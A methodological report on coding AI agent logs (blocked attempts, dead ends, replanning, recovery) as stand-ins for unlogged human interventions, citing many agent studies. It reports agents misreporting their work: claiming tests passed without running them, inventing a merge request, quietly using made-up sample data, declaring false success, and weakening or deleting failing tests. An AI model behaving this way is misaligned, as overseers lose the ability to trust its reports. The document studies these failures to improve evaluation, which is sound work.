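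The analyst should record a refused permission as both a blocked attempt and a human intervention if a person refused it, but only as a blocked attempt if the refusal came from a setting.

Exhausted budgets need particular care, because agents sometimes stop early and cite a lack of time. In *RoboARC*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents about three hours to solve each of 90 physical puzzles with simulated robots. The agent used up its budget in 40% of the 2,214 failed runs they analysed. In an estimated 28% more, it gave up, saying that time was running out. The researchers read 194 of the runs in which agents gave this reason, and in 31 of them more than an hour remained.

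The cause of a failure is harder to identify than the failure itself. Wang and colleagues assigned causes in two ways, by reading the agent's transcript and by replaying the robot's movements in the simulator. For the same step of the same run, the two methods agreed on the cause in only 135 of 293 cases (46%). Most often, they disagreed because the robot seemed from the transcript to have failed to carry out a good plan, while the replay showed that it had followed its commands and the plan was at fault. Someone who has only the transcript should therefore treat the causes they assign as provisional.

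### Ten identical retries

An agent that sends the same request ten times and gets the same refusal each time has failed ten times but met only one obstacle. The 140 errors in the invented two-week run could therefore come from 140 obstacles, or from 14 that the agent met ten times each.

A workable rule is to count consecutive calls as one blocked attempt if the tool, arguments and response are the same, and to record the number of tries. The example then counts as one blocked attempt with ten tries. The number of blocked attempts roughly indicates how many obstacles the agent met, and the number of tries roughly indicates how much effort it wasted. A new blocked attempt begins when the arguments or response change, or when the agent does something in between that could have removed the obstacle, such as logging in.

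Analysts commonly make the mistake of counting retries that the harness made automatically, which are not the agent's decisions. Another common mistake is merging failures because their error messages look alike, since "Permission denied" for two different files may mean two separate obstacles.

The rule can also split one obstacle into several if the agent makes trivial changes between tries. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents at Meta, uses a looser test that detects a loop when an agent makes the same or similar calls three or more times in a row. This catches an agent that adds a space to a command and tries again, but coders then have to agree on what counts as similar. It's easier to count exact repeats first and group related attempts afterwards.

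The failure rate also depends on whether sessions or individual tool calls are counted. In 14% of about 43,000 sessions, Nanda and colleagues detected what they call tool call failures, meaning that the agent repeatedly misused its tools or ignored their errors. In a later experiment at the same company, only about 5% of individual tool calls failed.

### When has an agent recovered?

Wink is a system that tries to correct misbehaving agents. While an agent works, Wink periodically has a language model inspect the record so far. If the model finds a problem, Wink adds guidance to the agent's conversation that is hidden from the user. For example, if an agent keeps reading a file that has not changed, the guidance is to stop and use the copy it already has. Nanda and colleagues consider the agent recovered if it does not repeat the same call with the same arguments.

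The researchers give that rule as their example for loops. For problems in general, another language model judged the 15 steps after the guidance and marked the agent as recovered only if the problem had stopped and the agent had made clear progress. The researchers applied this test to 10,554 sessions in which Wink had intervened.

| Problem | Recovered, sessions with one nudge | Recovered, sessions with several |
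|---|---|---|
| Loops | 94.3% | 73.8% |
| Tool call failures | 91.6% | 87.9% |
| Departures from the user's instructions | 87.8% | 78.5% |
| All | 90.9% | 79.1% |

These rates probably overstate recovery. The researchers checked dozens of sessions by hand and found that the judge was right in 85.7% of the cases it marked as recovered. If that accuracy held for every case it marked, confirmed recoveries after one nudge would make up about 78% of sessions instead of 91%, although the judge may also have missed some recoveries.

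These rates also don't measure unaided recovery, because a second system helped the agents, although no person did, and some agents had already got past the problem when late guidance arrived. A separate experiment gives a better idea of the guidance's effect. Wink's detector found a problem in 18.6% of its checks when Wink only monitored the agents, and in 15.1% when it also gave guidance. This improvement is real but far smaller than a 91% recovery rate might suggest. A report that uses such rates should state whether the harness included such a monitor.

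The same-call rule is useful because a script can apply it to any log, but an agent can satisfy it by switching to another useless action. *RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for household robots, uses a stricter measure. Its recovery rate is the share of observable physical failures after which the robot succeeds at the same task. A robot that drops a cup and moves on to the cutlery has not recovered, even if it never drops the cup again. An analyst can record both whether the agent stopped repeating the failed action and whether it achieved the intended result.

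### Dead ends

A dead end is a line of work that the agent gave up because it did not lead to the goal. Three conditions make this strict enough to code:

- The agent took several actions towards an identifiable result.
- It stopped without getting that result.
- It did not return to the same approach before the run ended.

A dead end usually appears in the trace as a group of calls that involve the same files or method, followed by a switch to something else. The agent may also undo its changes or write that the approach does not work. For example, an agent might spend an hour trying to speed up a program by storing earlier results, find that the program has become slower, restore the old code and try a different algorithm.

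When an agent plans a comparison from the start, the options it rejects are not dead ends, though they look similar. If it tests three compilers to find the fastest, it has to test the two slower ones to answer the question. The Dublin project's log of rejected hypotheses has the same ambiguity, because a rejected hypothesis may be a dead end or the useful result of an experiment.

Coders often count events in units that are too small. If an agent tries a threshold of 0.1, then 0.2, then 0.3, the first two tries do not count as two dead ends. Wang and colleagues make a helpful distinction between retrying and replanning after a miss. An agent that only changes a step size, a force or a threshold is still trying the same thing, whereas one that measures the scene again or chooses a new path has replanned. For software work, coders should write down an equivalent distinction before they start.

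Deleted or restored code is evidence of a dead end only when there is some sign that the work did not produce the intended result. An agent may also remove temporary code after it has served its purpose.

### Stuck agents and hindsight

*RoboARC* divides each of its puzzles, which include separating interlocked metal pieces and threading a rope through holes, into steps. It classifies a failed run as stuck if the step at which it stopped took at least a third of the run's time and included at least three failed attempts.

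Each puzzle came in two versions. In the privileged version, the agent could read the simulator's exact state and reset the scene any number of times. In the standard version, it had camera images and other sensor readings, and could not reset the scene.

| Agent's model | Puzzles solved, privileged | Puzzles solved, standard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.6% | 42.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 81.1% | 34.8% |
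| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.7% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 73.3% | 30.7% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 31.5% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 10.7% | 5.6% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 4.4% | 4.1% |

In a sample of 486 failed runs from the five agents whose logs included the necessary times, 53.5% of the standard runs and 37.6% of the privileged runs were stuck. These shares pool the five agents, so they don't show which models get stuck most often. They also leave out successful runs. Across all seven agents, 78% of standard runs and 45% of privileged runs failed. If the sample is typical, agents got stuck in roughly 42% of all standard runs and 17% of all privileged runs, a much wider gap than among failed runs alone.

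An analyst should code a stuck run as a dead end only if the agent decided to stop, and as unfinished if the agent was still trying when its budget ran out. Stuck runs were about equally common whether the budget ran out (49.5%) or the agent gave up for lack of time (48.2%). Similarly, a failed attempt in *RoboARC* may not have been blocked. A robot hand that closes on air has moved as the agent commanded but missed its target.

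Analysts often recognise a dead end only in hindsight, because a long struggle with one step is also quite normal in successful runs. In the 383 successful runs with times, the longest step took a median of 34.7% of the run. More than half of these runs therefore had a step long enough to meet the time condition for being stuck. In the failed runs, the step at which the agent stopped took a median of 31.6% of the run. In one failed run, GPT-6.1 Sol spent 89% of the time trying to snap a lampshade onto its base, and all 28 attempts failed. If another attempt had worked, analysts would see the first 28 as persistence rather than a dead end.

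Analysts should therefore read the whole log before coding any dead ends, and should not assume that the agent ought to have stopped sooner. The result will still depend on when the run ended. An approach that the agent dropped on Friday is a dead end if the run stopped that evening, but not if the run continued and the agent got the approach to work on Monday.

Mao and colleagues measure stagnation, the share of time that a robot spends on repetitive, unproductive attempts or without making progress. This is a good alternative when lines of work overlap, because nobody has to decide where each dead end begins and ends. Somebody still has to judge which attempts were unproductive, and that is also easier when they know how the run ended.

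### Replanning events

A replanning event is a recorded change to the plan or goal, whoever started it. The log must contain an earlier plan and a later one that differs in its goal, its method or the order of its main steps. The change may appear in a message from the agent or in an edit to a task list. For example, an agent may write that it will store the results in memory, and later write that memory is too small and it will use a database instead.

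If an agent first writes that it will fix a date error, and later that it will open the file, edit the calculation and run the tests, it has only added detail to the same plan. Routine updates can also be mistaken for replanning. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, tested their method on a research agent that revises its plan after its first few steps, whether or not anything has gone wrong. If an analyst counted every such update, the total would partly reflect the harness's update schedule.

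Jia and colleagues use language models to judge how well an agent's goal, plan and actions fit together. When an agent changes its plan, the plan quality criterion covers whether the new plan sufficiently addresses the trigger for the change. Logical consistency covers whether the agent justified the change using information it already had, and whether it acknowledged an error before correcting it. Plan adherence covers whether it carried out the new steps. An analyst can use these criteria to record what triggered the change, the agent's stated reason, whether the new plan deals with the trigger, and whether the agent followed it.

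The trigger is especially important for judging autonomy. In the shop website example, the developer told the agent to check the public holidays. Any change of plan that followed is a replanning event, but the developer's steering caused it, so it isn't evidence that the agent adapted by itself.

Plan quality is harder to judge than plan adherence. In tests on 117 runs, agreement between the model judge and human annotators on plan quality had a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 in one half of the data and 0.50 in the other. For plan adherence, kappa was 0.82 and 0.77. Evaluators can report the number of changed plans with some confidence, but should be more careful about claiming that the agent replanned well.

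Agents also change methods without announcing it. When the shop's agent could not read the live database, it made up sample orders and tested on those. Nothing in the log marked this as a new plan. An analyst should code it as a silent change of method, separately from replanning events, because there is no stated reason to assess and the analyst has to infer the old and new methods from the agent's actions.

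Some agents do not write plans. Jia and colleagues did not use their plan judges on two of their three datasets because the agents' plans did not appear in the record. Such an agent would have a replanning count of zero even if it changed its approach every ten minutes. A difference in replanning counts between two harnesses may therefore reflect only how much each agent writes down.

### Plans compared with actions

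Fewer than half of the coding sessions in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* had a recoverable plan, and even in those it was not always clear what the plan was. In 535 sessions, the agent had both a task list and a prose plan, and the two overlapped very little, with an average score of 0.275, where 1 is a perfect match. The task lists usually came early and followed the user's request, while the prose plans came later and described the next few steps in the code. An analyst who compared the two could easily mistake their differences for a change of plan.

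To measure departures from the plan, the researchers sorted planned and actual steps into six types, such as reading, writing and executing. They then found the longest series of planned steps that also occurred in the log in the same order:

divergence = 1 − (length of that series ÷ number of planned steps)

Suppose the plan is to read, write and execute, and the agent reads, executes, reads again and writes. The longest series of steps that appears in both in the same order, such as read then write, has two steps, so the divergence is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. Across the sessions, divergence averaged 0.357, and agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps.

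This method misses many changes that a person would call replanning. An agent that drops one algorithm and writes another may have a divergence of zero, because both approaches involve writing code and running it. The logs were also much longer than the plans, with a median of 59 actions against six planned steps, so a matching series could occur by chance. Divergence is a reasonable way to compare thousands of sessions, but an analyst who wants to count replanning events in one run still has to read the plans.

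### What agents leave out of their reports

The agent's final summary is a poor source for these events because it leaves out most of the agent's actions. The same study compared 5,115 summaries with the session logs and found that a summary referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions on average. Some omission is inevitable, since the median summary made four claims. But when a language model tried to reconstruct the types of action from the summary alone, its average score was only 0.20 out of 1.

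The omissions are a particular problem for replanning. In the 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a summary, the summary tended to match the log when the agent had followed its plan. The further the agent had departed from the plan, the more the summary resembled the plan rather than the log (a correlation of 0.55). A reader of the summary is therefore most likely to miss a change of plan when the change was large. The correlation does not show that agents were hiding anything, and the summaries could still be right about the outcome.

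Some agents made claims that the log did not support. One reported that all tests had passed when it had searched the test files but never run them. Another reported creating a request to merge its code, but the log contained no such action.

Using a language model to check the claims did not solve the problem. The researchers hand-coded 99 claims that the model had judged, without seeing its answers. The model found support in the log for 67% of them, while the human coding found support for only 36%. They disagreed on 44 claims, and in 37 of those the model was the one that found support. Agreement was very low (kappa = 0.185). The 99 claims were among those that simple matching rules could not settle, so the 36% figure does not measure the accuracy of agents' summaries in general.

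An event should count only if the analyst can point to the lines of the log where it happened. The agent's summary can help locate those lines, but a sentence such as "I overcame several obstacles" is not evidence that any occurred. If a language model codes the events, people should code a sample without seeing its answers and check whether its errors mostly favour the agent.

### One failure, coded once

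In this invented log, a user has asked an agent for a chart of last year's river levels.

| Line | Time | What the log records | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 | The agent plans to get daily levels from the water agency's data service and draw the chart | First plan |
| 2 | 09:02 | It requests the year's levels; the service refuses because the account lacks permission | Blocked attempt A |
| 3 | 09:02 | Same request, same refusal | A, second try |
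| 4 | 09:03 | Same request, same refusal | A, third try |
| 5 | 09:05 | It requests January only; same refusal | Blocked attempt B |
| 6 | 09:07 | It writes that the service refuses access and that it will use the agency's yearly report | Replanning event; end of the dead end in lines 2–5 |
| 7 | 09:08 | It downloads the report | None |
| 8 | 09:12 | It copies out the table of levels, which has 363 rows | None |
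| 9 | 09:13 | It runs a script to look for missing days and finds two | None |
| 10 | 09:16 | It rereads a page and adds the two days | Self-correction |
| 11 | 09:18 | It draws the chart | None |
| 12 | 09:19 | It reports that the chart shows levels from the data service | Incorrect claim |

The four blocked attempts, one dead end and one replanning event all come from one missing permission, so it would be a mistake to report that the agent overcame six obstacles. Counting the missing days in line 9 as a failed check would raise the total to seven, even though the script in that line ran normally.

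To prevent this, the analyst should number each underlying failure and attach every related event to it. Lines 2 to 6 then become failure 1, with two distinct blocked attempts (four tries), one dead end and one replanning event. A report can give all these figures but should never add them together. For a single count of obstacles, it should use the number of underlying failures, which here is one.

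Whether the agent counts as having recovered also depends on the recovery rule. The agent never repeats the request in lines 2 to 4 after 09:03, so under the same-call rule it has recovered from blocked attempt A. Yet its next request gets the same refusal. Clear progress begins with the download at 09:08, and the agent does not have a complete set of levels until 09:16. Someone who coded only the summary in line 12 would find no failure, dead end or change of plan.

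The record also needs to show who resolved each problem. *SEA-Eval* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from one task to the next, separates how often the agent finds and corrects an error by itself during a task from how often the user corrects it, reverses a command or otherwise intervenes. Neither measure can replace the other, because a run may have many self-corrections and many interventions, or few of either.

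The same separation works for coding a log only if the analyst allows for missing information. Each failure should have an entry for how it ended: a recorded human act, an automatic one, no human act on record, or no resolution. In the river example, nobody typed anything between the last refusal and the new plan, but a person might have added the yearly report to the agent's instruction file at 09:06. Without an intervention log, the analyst should therefore code failure 1 as "no human act on record" rather than as self-recovery.

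## Can blocked attempts, dead ends and replanning replace a missing intervention count?

Blocked attempts, dead ends and replanning generally cannot replace a missing intervention count. They record the difficulties an agent met, but people may have helped with all of them or none. The best reason to report these events is that they provide information an intervention count leaves out.

Suppose two agents each finish a task without human help. One meets no obstacles, while the other meets a dozen and gets past them all. Both have an intervention count of zero, but only the second has shown that it can recover from obstacles by itself.

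*Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (Lee, 2026) describes a group of agents that wrote, ran and repaired tests for the screens of a large business application with no human input. Of the ten families of tests, the accessibility tests passed on the first attempt. Another family, which involved refreshing a page of details, passed only after six rounds of repair, with fixes for timeouts, interface calls and browser handling. Both families have an intervention count of zero, and only the record of failures shows that one of them needed repeated repair. That difference is relevant to deciding whether to leave such a system running overnight.

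The comparison works because Lee's system ran without human input by design. If people had been supervising it, they might have given it advice in each of the six rounds of repair, and the record of failures would look much the same.

### The same obstacles with different amounts of help

A little algebra shows what is missing. Let B be the number of blocked attempts in a run, with identical retries grouped together. Each blocked attempt ends in one of three ways: the agent recovers by itself (S), a person helps (A), or the agent abandons what it was trying to do (D). So:

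B = S + A + D

People also give help that no blocked attempt prompted, such as suggesting a better method while the work is going well. If P is the number of these interventions, and each blocked attempt that receives help takes exactly one intervention, the total number of interventions is:

H = A + P

Two runs can have the same B and very different values of H:

| | Mostly independent run | Heavily assisted run |
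|---|---|---|
| Blocked attempts (B) | 20 | 20 |
| Self-recoveries (S) | 18 | 5 |
| Blocked attempts resolved with human help (A) | 1 | 14 |
| Abandoned (D) | 1 | 1 |
| Unprompted help (P) | 2 | 6 |
| Interventions (H) | 3 | 20 |

A report that gave only the number of blocked attempts would describe these runs identically, although people intervened nearly seven times as often in one of them. The share of blocked attempts that ended in self-recovery would distinguish them (90% against 25%), but calculating it requires knowing who resolved each blocked attempt, which the logs don't record.

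Knowing how only some of the blocked attempts ended is of limited help. Suppose a log shows that 12 of the 20 blocked attempts ended in self-recovery and one in abandonment. The other seven could have ended in any of the three ways, so A is at most 7, and between 12 and 19 attempts (60% to 95%) ended in self-recovery. But H still has no upper limit, because P, the number of unprompted interventions, is unknown. If nobody gave unprompted help, people intervened at most seven times. If they made 30 suggestions while the work was going well, the total could be as high as 37.

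It is also hard to prove that an agent recovered on its own, because people can help outside the session. The analyst needs evidence that nobody could have intervened, for example because the agent was working at night on a machine that nobody could reach. But that evidence would also rule out unprompted help during those hours, so the analyst would already know that the intervention count was zero and would not need a proxy for it.

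The assumption of one intervention per helped block is often wrong. Restoring a single database permission may clear four blocked attempts, while a hard-to-fix fault may take several messages. In the heavily assisted run, people helped with 14 blocked attempts. If each intervention cleared two of them, H would be 7 + 6 = 13. If each blocked attempt took two interventions, H would be 28 + 6 = 34.

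Blocked attempts can replace the count in one kind of system, where every blocked action must go to a person and people do nothing else. S, D and P are then all zero, and H equals B. Kolluri and colleagues' simulated approvals fit this case, because each failed policy check counted as one approval and the simulated user gave no other help. H no longer equals B once the agent can look for a way around the block or the user can volunteer advice, as most agents and users can.

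### Why more obstacles can mean less help

When tasks differ in difficulty, blocked attempts are often a rough guide to how much human help the agent received. A hard task gives the agent more chances to fail and people more reasons to step in, so both numbers rise together.

Good steering can reduce blocked attempts while increasing the number of human interventions, H. Suppose an agent meets 20 blocked attempts on a hard task, and people help with three of them and give no other advice, so H is 3. A more experienced supervisor handles the same task by giving five pieces of advice early on, which prevent 12 of the blocked attempts. Of the eight that remain, one needs help, so H is 6. Blocked attempts have fallen from 20 to eight while interventions have doubled. An analyst who assumed that fewer blocked attempts meant less help would wrongly conclude that the agent received less help from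 the second supervisor.

The rules for when an agent must ask for help can have the same effect. Lee's agents got stuck in a sequence of failures that ran to 113 reports, and they repeatedly used up their limit of 16 retries. Lee recommends handing a problem to a human reviewer after a fixed number of tries, and suggests six or seven because every family that eventually passed did so within seven. Under this rule, the system would have called someone early in the sequence. With the same model, the intervention count would have risen from zero to at least one, and most of the failures would not have happened.

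Without knowing the tasks, the supervisors and the rules for asking for help, an analyst can't tell whether a large number of blocked attempts indicates more help or less.

### Obstacles that leave no trace

So far, B has been the true number of actions that did not take effect. An analyst can count only those visible in the log, and careful agents tend to reveal more of them.

Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, gave agents 519 tasks on copies of seven types of website, including shopping, email and hotel booking. The agents attempted each task twice, once on the normal site and once with a planted obstacle, such as a decoy product, a temporary server error or a false message that a change had been saved. The researchers judged success by whether the site's stored data had changed correctly, regardless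 of what the agent claimed. The obstacles lowered the success rates of the six main agents by an average of 22.9 percentage points. The researchers call these obstacles "interventions", but no human helped the agents in either version, so the experiment shows that obstacles can increase without any increase in human help.

In one of the tasks, the agent has to put the cheapest electronics product in the shopping cart. With the obstacle in place, the site ignores the first two attempts to add a product but reports that they succeeded. An agent that checks the cart after each attempt will find it empty twice and succeed on the third try, so its log will contain two failures and a recovery. An agent that trusts the message will stop after the first attempt, and its log will contain no failures. An analyst who counts blocked attempts will conclude that the first agent had more trouble, even though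 only that agent completed the task.

People's results on 140 of the tasks fit this pattern. On first attempts, the obstacles lowered their success rate by only 10 points but raised the median number of browser events, such as clicks and keystrokes, from 37 to 47. People coped with the obstacles largely by doing more, which would make their logs longer.

Agents often stopped too soon. Among the runs that the six main agents declared finished despite an obstacle, between 54% and 85% had failed, depending on the agent. For obstacles that mainly required the agent to abandon one path and try another, the researchers labelled 216 of 289 failures as "misleading success". A simple rule assigned this label whenever the agent had declared the task finished, a required change was missing, and the agent's last recorded thought contained a word such as "saved", "success" or "done". The label therefore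 does not establish that the 216 failures were dead ends that left no event in the log.

Some of those 216 runs probably contained visible failures, because many obstacles of this kind were server errors. Failed runs in this group were also slightly longer than successful ones, by an average of 2.4 steps, which Yin and colleagues interpret as a sign that agents had tried to recover. The evidence therefore shows that an agent's statement that it has finished is a poor reason to code a self-recovery, but not how many obstacles went unrecorded.

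### Persistence without progress

In Lee's study, the system generated 300 reports over 126 days, and 113 consecutive reports failed. During that stretch, the planning agent kept producing sensible ideas for tests, but the coding agent never produced code that the rest of the system could extract and run. Someone writing an enthusiastic summary could make this look like remarkable persistence by truthfully stating that the system met more than a hundred failures, kept proposing tests and never asked for help.

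The system also made no progress. Its failures all occurred at the same stage and may well have had a single cause. If they did, an analyst who groups events by underlying failure should report one unresolved failure. Continuing after a failure shows only that nothing stopped the system. It counts as self-recovery only if the next attempts achieve what the failed one was meant to achieve.

Even a passing test may not meet that standard. Seven of the ten families ended with all their remaining tests passing, but in two of them the agents had made the tests easier. In one, the agents rewrote a test that required a value of exactly 5 so that it accepted almost any nonzero value. In the other, they deleted a test after repeatedly failing to repair it. Lee argues that 50%, which excludes these two families, is a more meaningful success rate than 70%. One of the seven families passed on its first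 attempt, so it had nothing to recover from. If each family counts as one unit in the formula, S falls from six to four, because the two families with easier tests belong under abandonment.

The percentages may not apply to other systems because they come from only ten families in one application, and Lee assigned all the categories without a second coder. But the problem also arises outside software tests. An analyst has to check both the result and the standard for success whenever the agent can change that standard.

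Lee recommends that a person approve any change that weakens or removes a test. Under that rule, both of these cases would have required an intervention. The analyst would have coded them as human help instead of self-recovery, although the agents' ability to repair tests would have been the same.

### Who changed the plan?

Replanning events seem closer to what an evaluator wants to know, because deciding what to do next is a large part of working independently. But the new plan often comes from a person.

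*PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that operates ordinary computer programs by looking at screenshots. It shows its plan to the user, who can correct it by typing an instruction, marking the screenshot or editing the steps. If the agent keeps repeating the same actions and the screen barely changes, the software itself stops the current step, marks it as failed and proposes a recovery step. Both the user's corrections and the software's recoveries produce a new version of the remaining steps.

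The researchers first let the agent attempt 38 difficult tasks alone. It failed or only partly succeeded on 26. One researcher then supervised new attempts at those 26, intervening 2.04 times per task on average. Results improved on 23 tasks, and 17 became complete successes.

Typed guidance helped resolve 11 cases, while marked screenshots and automatic replanning each helped resolve nine. Automatic replanning resolved only three by itself. A list of plan changes from these attempts that omitted their causes would therefore make the agent seem much better at adapting than it was. Attributing every change to the researcher would also be wrong, because the software contributed to some repairs.

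The experiment can't show how much the help improved the results, because there was no second unaided attempt for comparison. The agent had just done badly on all 26 tasks, and some would probably have gone better on a second attempt anyway. The helper also knew the system unusually well, and Venkatesan and colleagues describe the results as an upper bound on what this kind of help can achieve.

Plover keeps a history of its plans and labels each version with its cause, such as a typed instruction, a marked screenshot or automatic replanning. The labels let an analyst separate the changes that people started from those that the software started, which a count of replanning events alone would mix together. The history is still not a complete intervention log, because a person can also take direct control of the computer the agent is using, and Plover does not yet incorporate those actions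 into the plan.

Replanning can also be a sign of failure. When researchers had Plover replay 25 recorded workflows without help, the plans that repeated more phases of the work tended to end further from the intended result. The researchers suggest that the repeated phases were often unsuccessful attempts to recover. An analyst who counted each return to an earlier phase as resilience would rate some of the worst runs highest.

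### MatHarness, with and without its intervention list

Fei and colleagues' paper on their alloy project reports 16 human interventions, along with six revisions of the plan, two revisions of the goal and at least four failures from which the system recovered automatically. Someone who saw only the revisions and recoveries would probably think the agents had run into problems and changed course by themselves.

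The list of interventions gives a different impression, since it attributes both revisions of the goal to people. Fei and colleagues do not list the six revisions of the plan individually, so it is impossible to say exactly how many a person approved. But they describe the project's main changes of direction, which can be matched with the listed interventions.

| Change of direction | What prompted it | What a person did |
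|---|---|---|
| Stop relying on a fast approximate model, except to decide which simulations to run first | More accurate simulations contradicted the model | Confirmed the change |
| Use the same sampling density for every crystal face | An auditing agent found that the comparisons were inconsistent | Adopted the rule |
| Run extra simulations of formate, one of the molecules on the surface | The auditing agent found a flaw in the main claim | Moved computing time to them from another calculation |
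| Broaden the thesis to cover the shape of the surface | The results differed between crystal faces | Steered the goal |

The formate simulations show why both records are necessary. The draft paper's main claim was that formate draws zinc to the surface on one crystal face and drives it away on another. The auditing agent noticed that the two results also differed in how densely formate covered the surface, so the crystal face might not be the cause. Extra simulations showed that, at low coverage, formate draws zinc to the surface on both faces, and the final version dropped the original claim. The agents deserve credit for finding the flaw, but a person decided to spend computing time on resolving it. Counting only interventions would omit the agents' contribution, and counting only replanning events would omit the person's.

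An account of how agents adapted can easily leave out the people involved. Fei and colleagues argue that a fixed workflow could not have done this research, and they give three examples of decisions that emerged as results came in: overriding the fast model, correcting the sampling density and adding the formate simulations. Their list of interventions includes a human decision on each of them. Both accounts can be true, since agents can propose a change that a person then approves. But if autonomy means carrying out a task without a person deciding, these decisions were shared between agents and people.

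It is less clear how much the human decisions mattered. The list contains no refusals, so in most cases a reader cannot tell whether the person considered the alternatives or just agreed. If every proposal would have gone ahead anyway, the agents may have been capable of more independence than a reader would infer from the 16 interventions. Counting replanning events would not resolve this either.

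Even with both records, the repair of the restart fault could be counted under either A or S, because the paper credits both a person and the system. A single project also gives only one pair of numbers, eight revisions and 16 interventions, which is not enough to show whether projects with more revisions generally have more or fewer interventions.

### What it would take to validate the proxy

Medical researchers have a similar problem when the outcome they care about takes too long to measure. A cancer trial may measure whether tumours shrink, for example, because it would take years to find out whether patients live longer. Tumour size is then a surrogate endpoint, and it can mislead, since a drug may shrink tumours without prolonging life. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for deciding whether a surrogate is good enough. For agents, the equivalent of the drug is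 a change to the model, the harness or the supervision. If blocked attempts are the surrogate for interventions, the criteria become:

- The change affects the number of blocked attempts.
- The change affects the number of interventions.
- The number of blocked attempts is related to the number of interventions.
- Among runs with the same number of blocked attempts, the change makes no further difference to the number of interventions.

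The last condition is much stronger than a correlation. Suppose a team replaces its model and goes from the heavily assisted run in the earlier table to the mostly independent one. Interventions fall from 20 to 3, but both runs have 20 blocked attempts, so the surrogate shows no improvement. Blocked attempts might still correlate strongly with interventions across the team's other work, because hard tasks increase both.

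To test the criteria, researchers would need many runs with reliable intervention logs. The people coding the blocked attempts, dead ends and replanning events should not see those logs, because the logs may influence how they code an ambiguous recovery. The runs should repeat the same tasks with different models and styles of supervision. The researchers should then use the coded events to predict the number of interventions in new runs and check how far off the predictions are.

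None of the studies above was designed to test whether blocked attempts, dead ends and replanning predict interventions. Nobody intervened in the browser tasks or the test repairs, so there is no variation in interventions to predict. The Plover researchers helped only with tasks that had already gone badly, and the alloy project was a single run. The *AutoResearchClaw* experiment compared seven amounts of scripted help, so it could show whether help reduces dead ends, but not whether dead ends predict how often people choose to step in. A large collection of session logs such as SWE-chat would allow an easy first test, because the logs contain both the agents' errors and the users' messages. The test would miss help that users gave outside the session, so it could validate the proxy only for recorded interventions.

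A robot experiment comes closer to the right design. In *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (Talwar, Nijs and colleagues, 2026), an agent controlled a robotic arm by writing and running its own code. It attempted nine tasks with children's toys, such as stacking cups and fitting blocks into matching holes, five times each, and succeeded in 30 of the 45 trials. The researchers defined the permitted interventions in advance. A person could stand a fallen object upright or return it to the table, and either the operator or the arm's safety system could stop the movement.

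These trials are useful for a validation study because the rule for intervening was the same throughout, and comparing repeated runs of the same task removes much of the effect of difficulty. The rule also leaves little room for unprompted help. For example, nobody may suggest a better way to hold a cup. P should therefore be close to zero, and the remaining question is how well the log shows the problems that led people to act.

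A session log may not reveal blocked attempts well. If the gripper knocks over a cup, there may be no error message, because the arm moved as the code instructed. Talwar and colleagues planned to measure success, duration, tool calls, tokens (the units of text a model processes) and the share of tokens spent on reasoning in each trial, but not blocked attempts. However, they released the session logs and camera recordings, so one group of coders could count obstacles from the logs and another could count interventions from the video.

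The results would apply to one model, one arm and one set of written instructions. Those instructions contain a lot of help that no intervention count would include, such as warnings about mistakes the researchers had encountered while preparing them. Better warnings could prevent both obstacles and interventions, or only obstacles that the agent would have overcome anyway. In the second case, there would be fewer blocked attempts but the same number of interventions.

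Experience could also change how blocked attempts relate to interventions. After some of the successful trials, the researchers rearranged the objects and asked the agent to repeat the task with its earlier session still available. The agent took about half as long and made half as many tool calls. Fewer actions give it fewer chances to be blocked, but a cup may be just as likely to fall off the table. A proxy that worked on first attempts would therefore need a separate test on repeated ones.

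## What should a report say when interventions were not logged?

No study has yet shown that blocked attempts, dead ends or replanning events can replace an intervention count. A team that kept no intervention log can still publish a descriptive report, which gives an account of what the team observed in a run and makes no estimate of what it did not observe. It should contain:

- a plain statement that nobody logged the interventions, with the reason
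- the people who could have intervened, and the channels they could have used
- the human acts the team knows about, before, during and after the run
- counts of events, with coding rules and denominators
- the outcome, including any runs the team abandoned
- the session log, or as much of it as the team can release

The reason interventions were not logged affects how readers should interpret the rest of the report. If a team never meant to report on autonomy, the missing interventions could be of any kind and from any day. If the team kept a log for a week and then stopped because everyone was too busy fixing problems, the unlogged days probably had the most interventions.

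The list of people and channels shows how much help the session log could have missed. The report should group known human actions by the stage when they happened, so that readers can see fixes made in rehearsals as well as help during the main run.

### What published evaluations leave out

Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators record exactly when, why and how people intervene, and that they analyse and publish the agent's logs. Published logs let outsiders check the claims and look for things the evaluators missed, although they don't make a long run repeatable. The researchers also surveyed other evaluations of agents on long, real-world tasks and found that almost every one lacked at least one basic practice: a clear definition of what it measured, a record of human interventions, public logs, or an account of cost alongside capability. They warn that headline results can overstate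 an agent's autonomy if evaluators don't document interventions carefully.

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) offers a checklist that is more useful for the event counts. It comes from a review of 102 evaluations of whether agents exceed their authority, cheat, or stop when they should. According to the checklist, evaluators should define what counts as one attempt, report the budget and whether the agent knew it, separate the items in this table, and release a record of every step.

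| Item on the checklist | Fully | Partly | No, unclear or not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separates blocked attempts from those that took effect | 11 | 12 | 79 |
| Separates a safe stop from a failure | 26 | 11 | 65 |
| Separates an exhausted budget from a failure | 10 | 10 | 82 |
| Releases a record of every step | 20 | 6 | 76 |

Each row adds up to 102. The "blocked attempts" here are only attempts to exceed the agent's authority. The review's headline figure of 23 evaluations that distinguish blocked attempts from effects includes the 12 that do so only partly. In 90 of the evaluations, it was unclear whether the agent knew its budget. These counts cover only the evaluations that Bouke found, and a second coder agreed with the first on only about three-quarters of such distinctions.

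The checklist has no entry for advice or corrections from a person. A team that followed it fully would have an excellent record of the agent's attempts but might not know how much help the agent received.

### A model paragraph

This paragraph describes an invented run:

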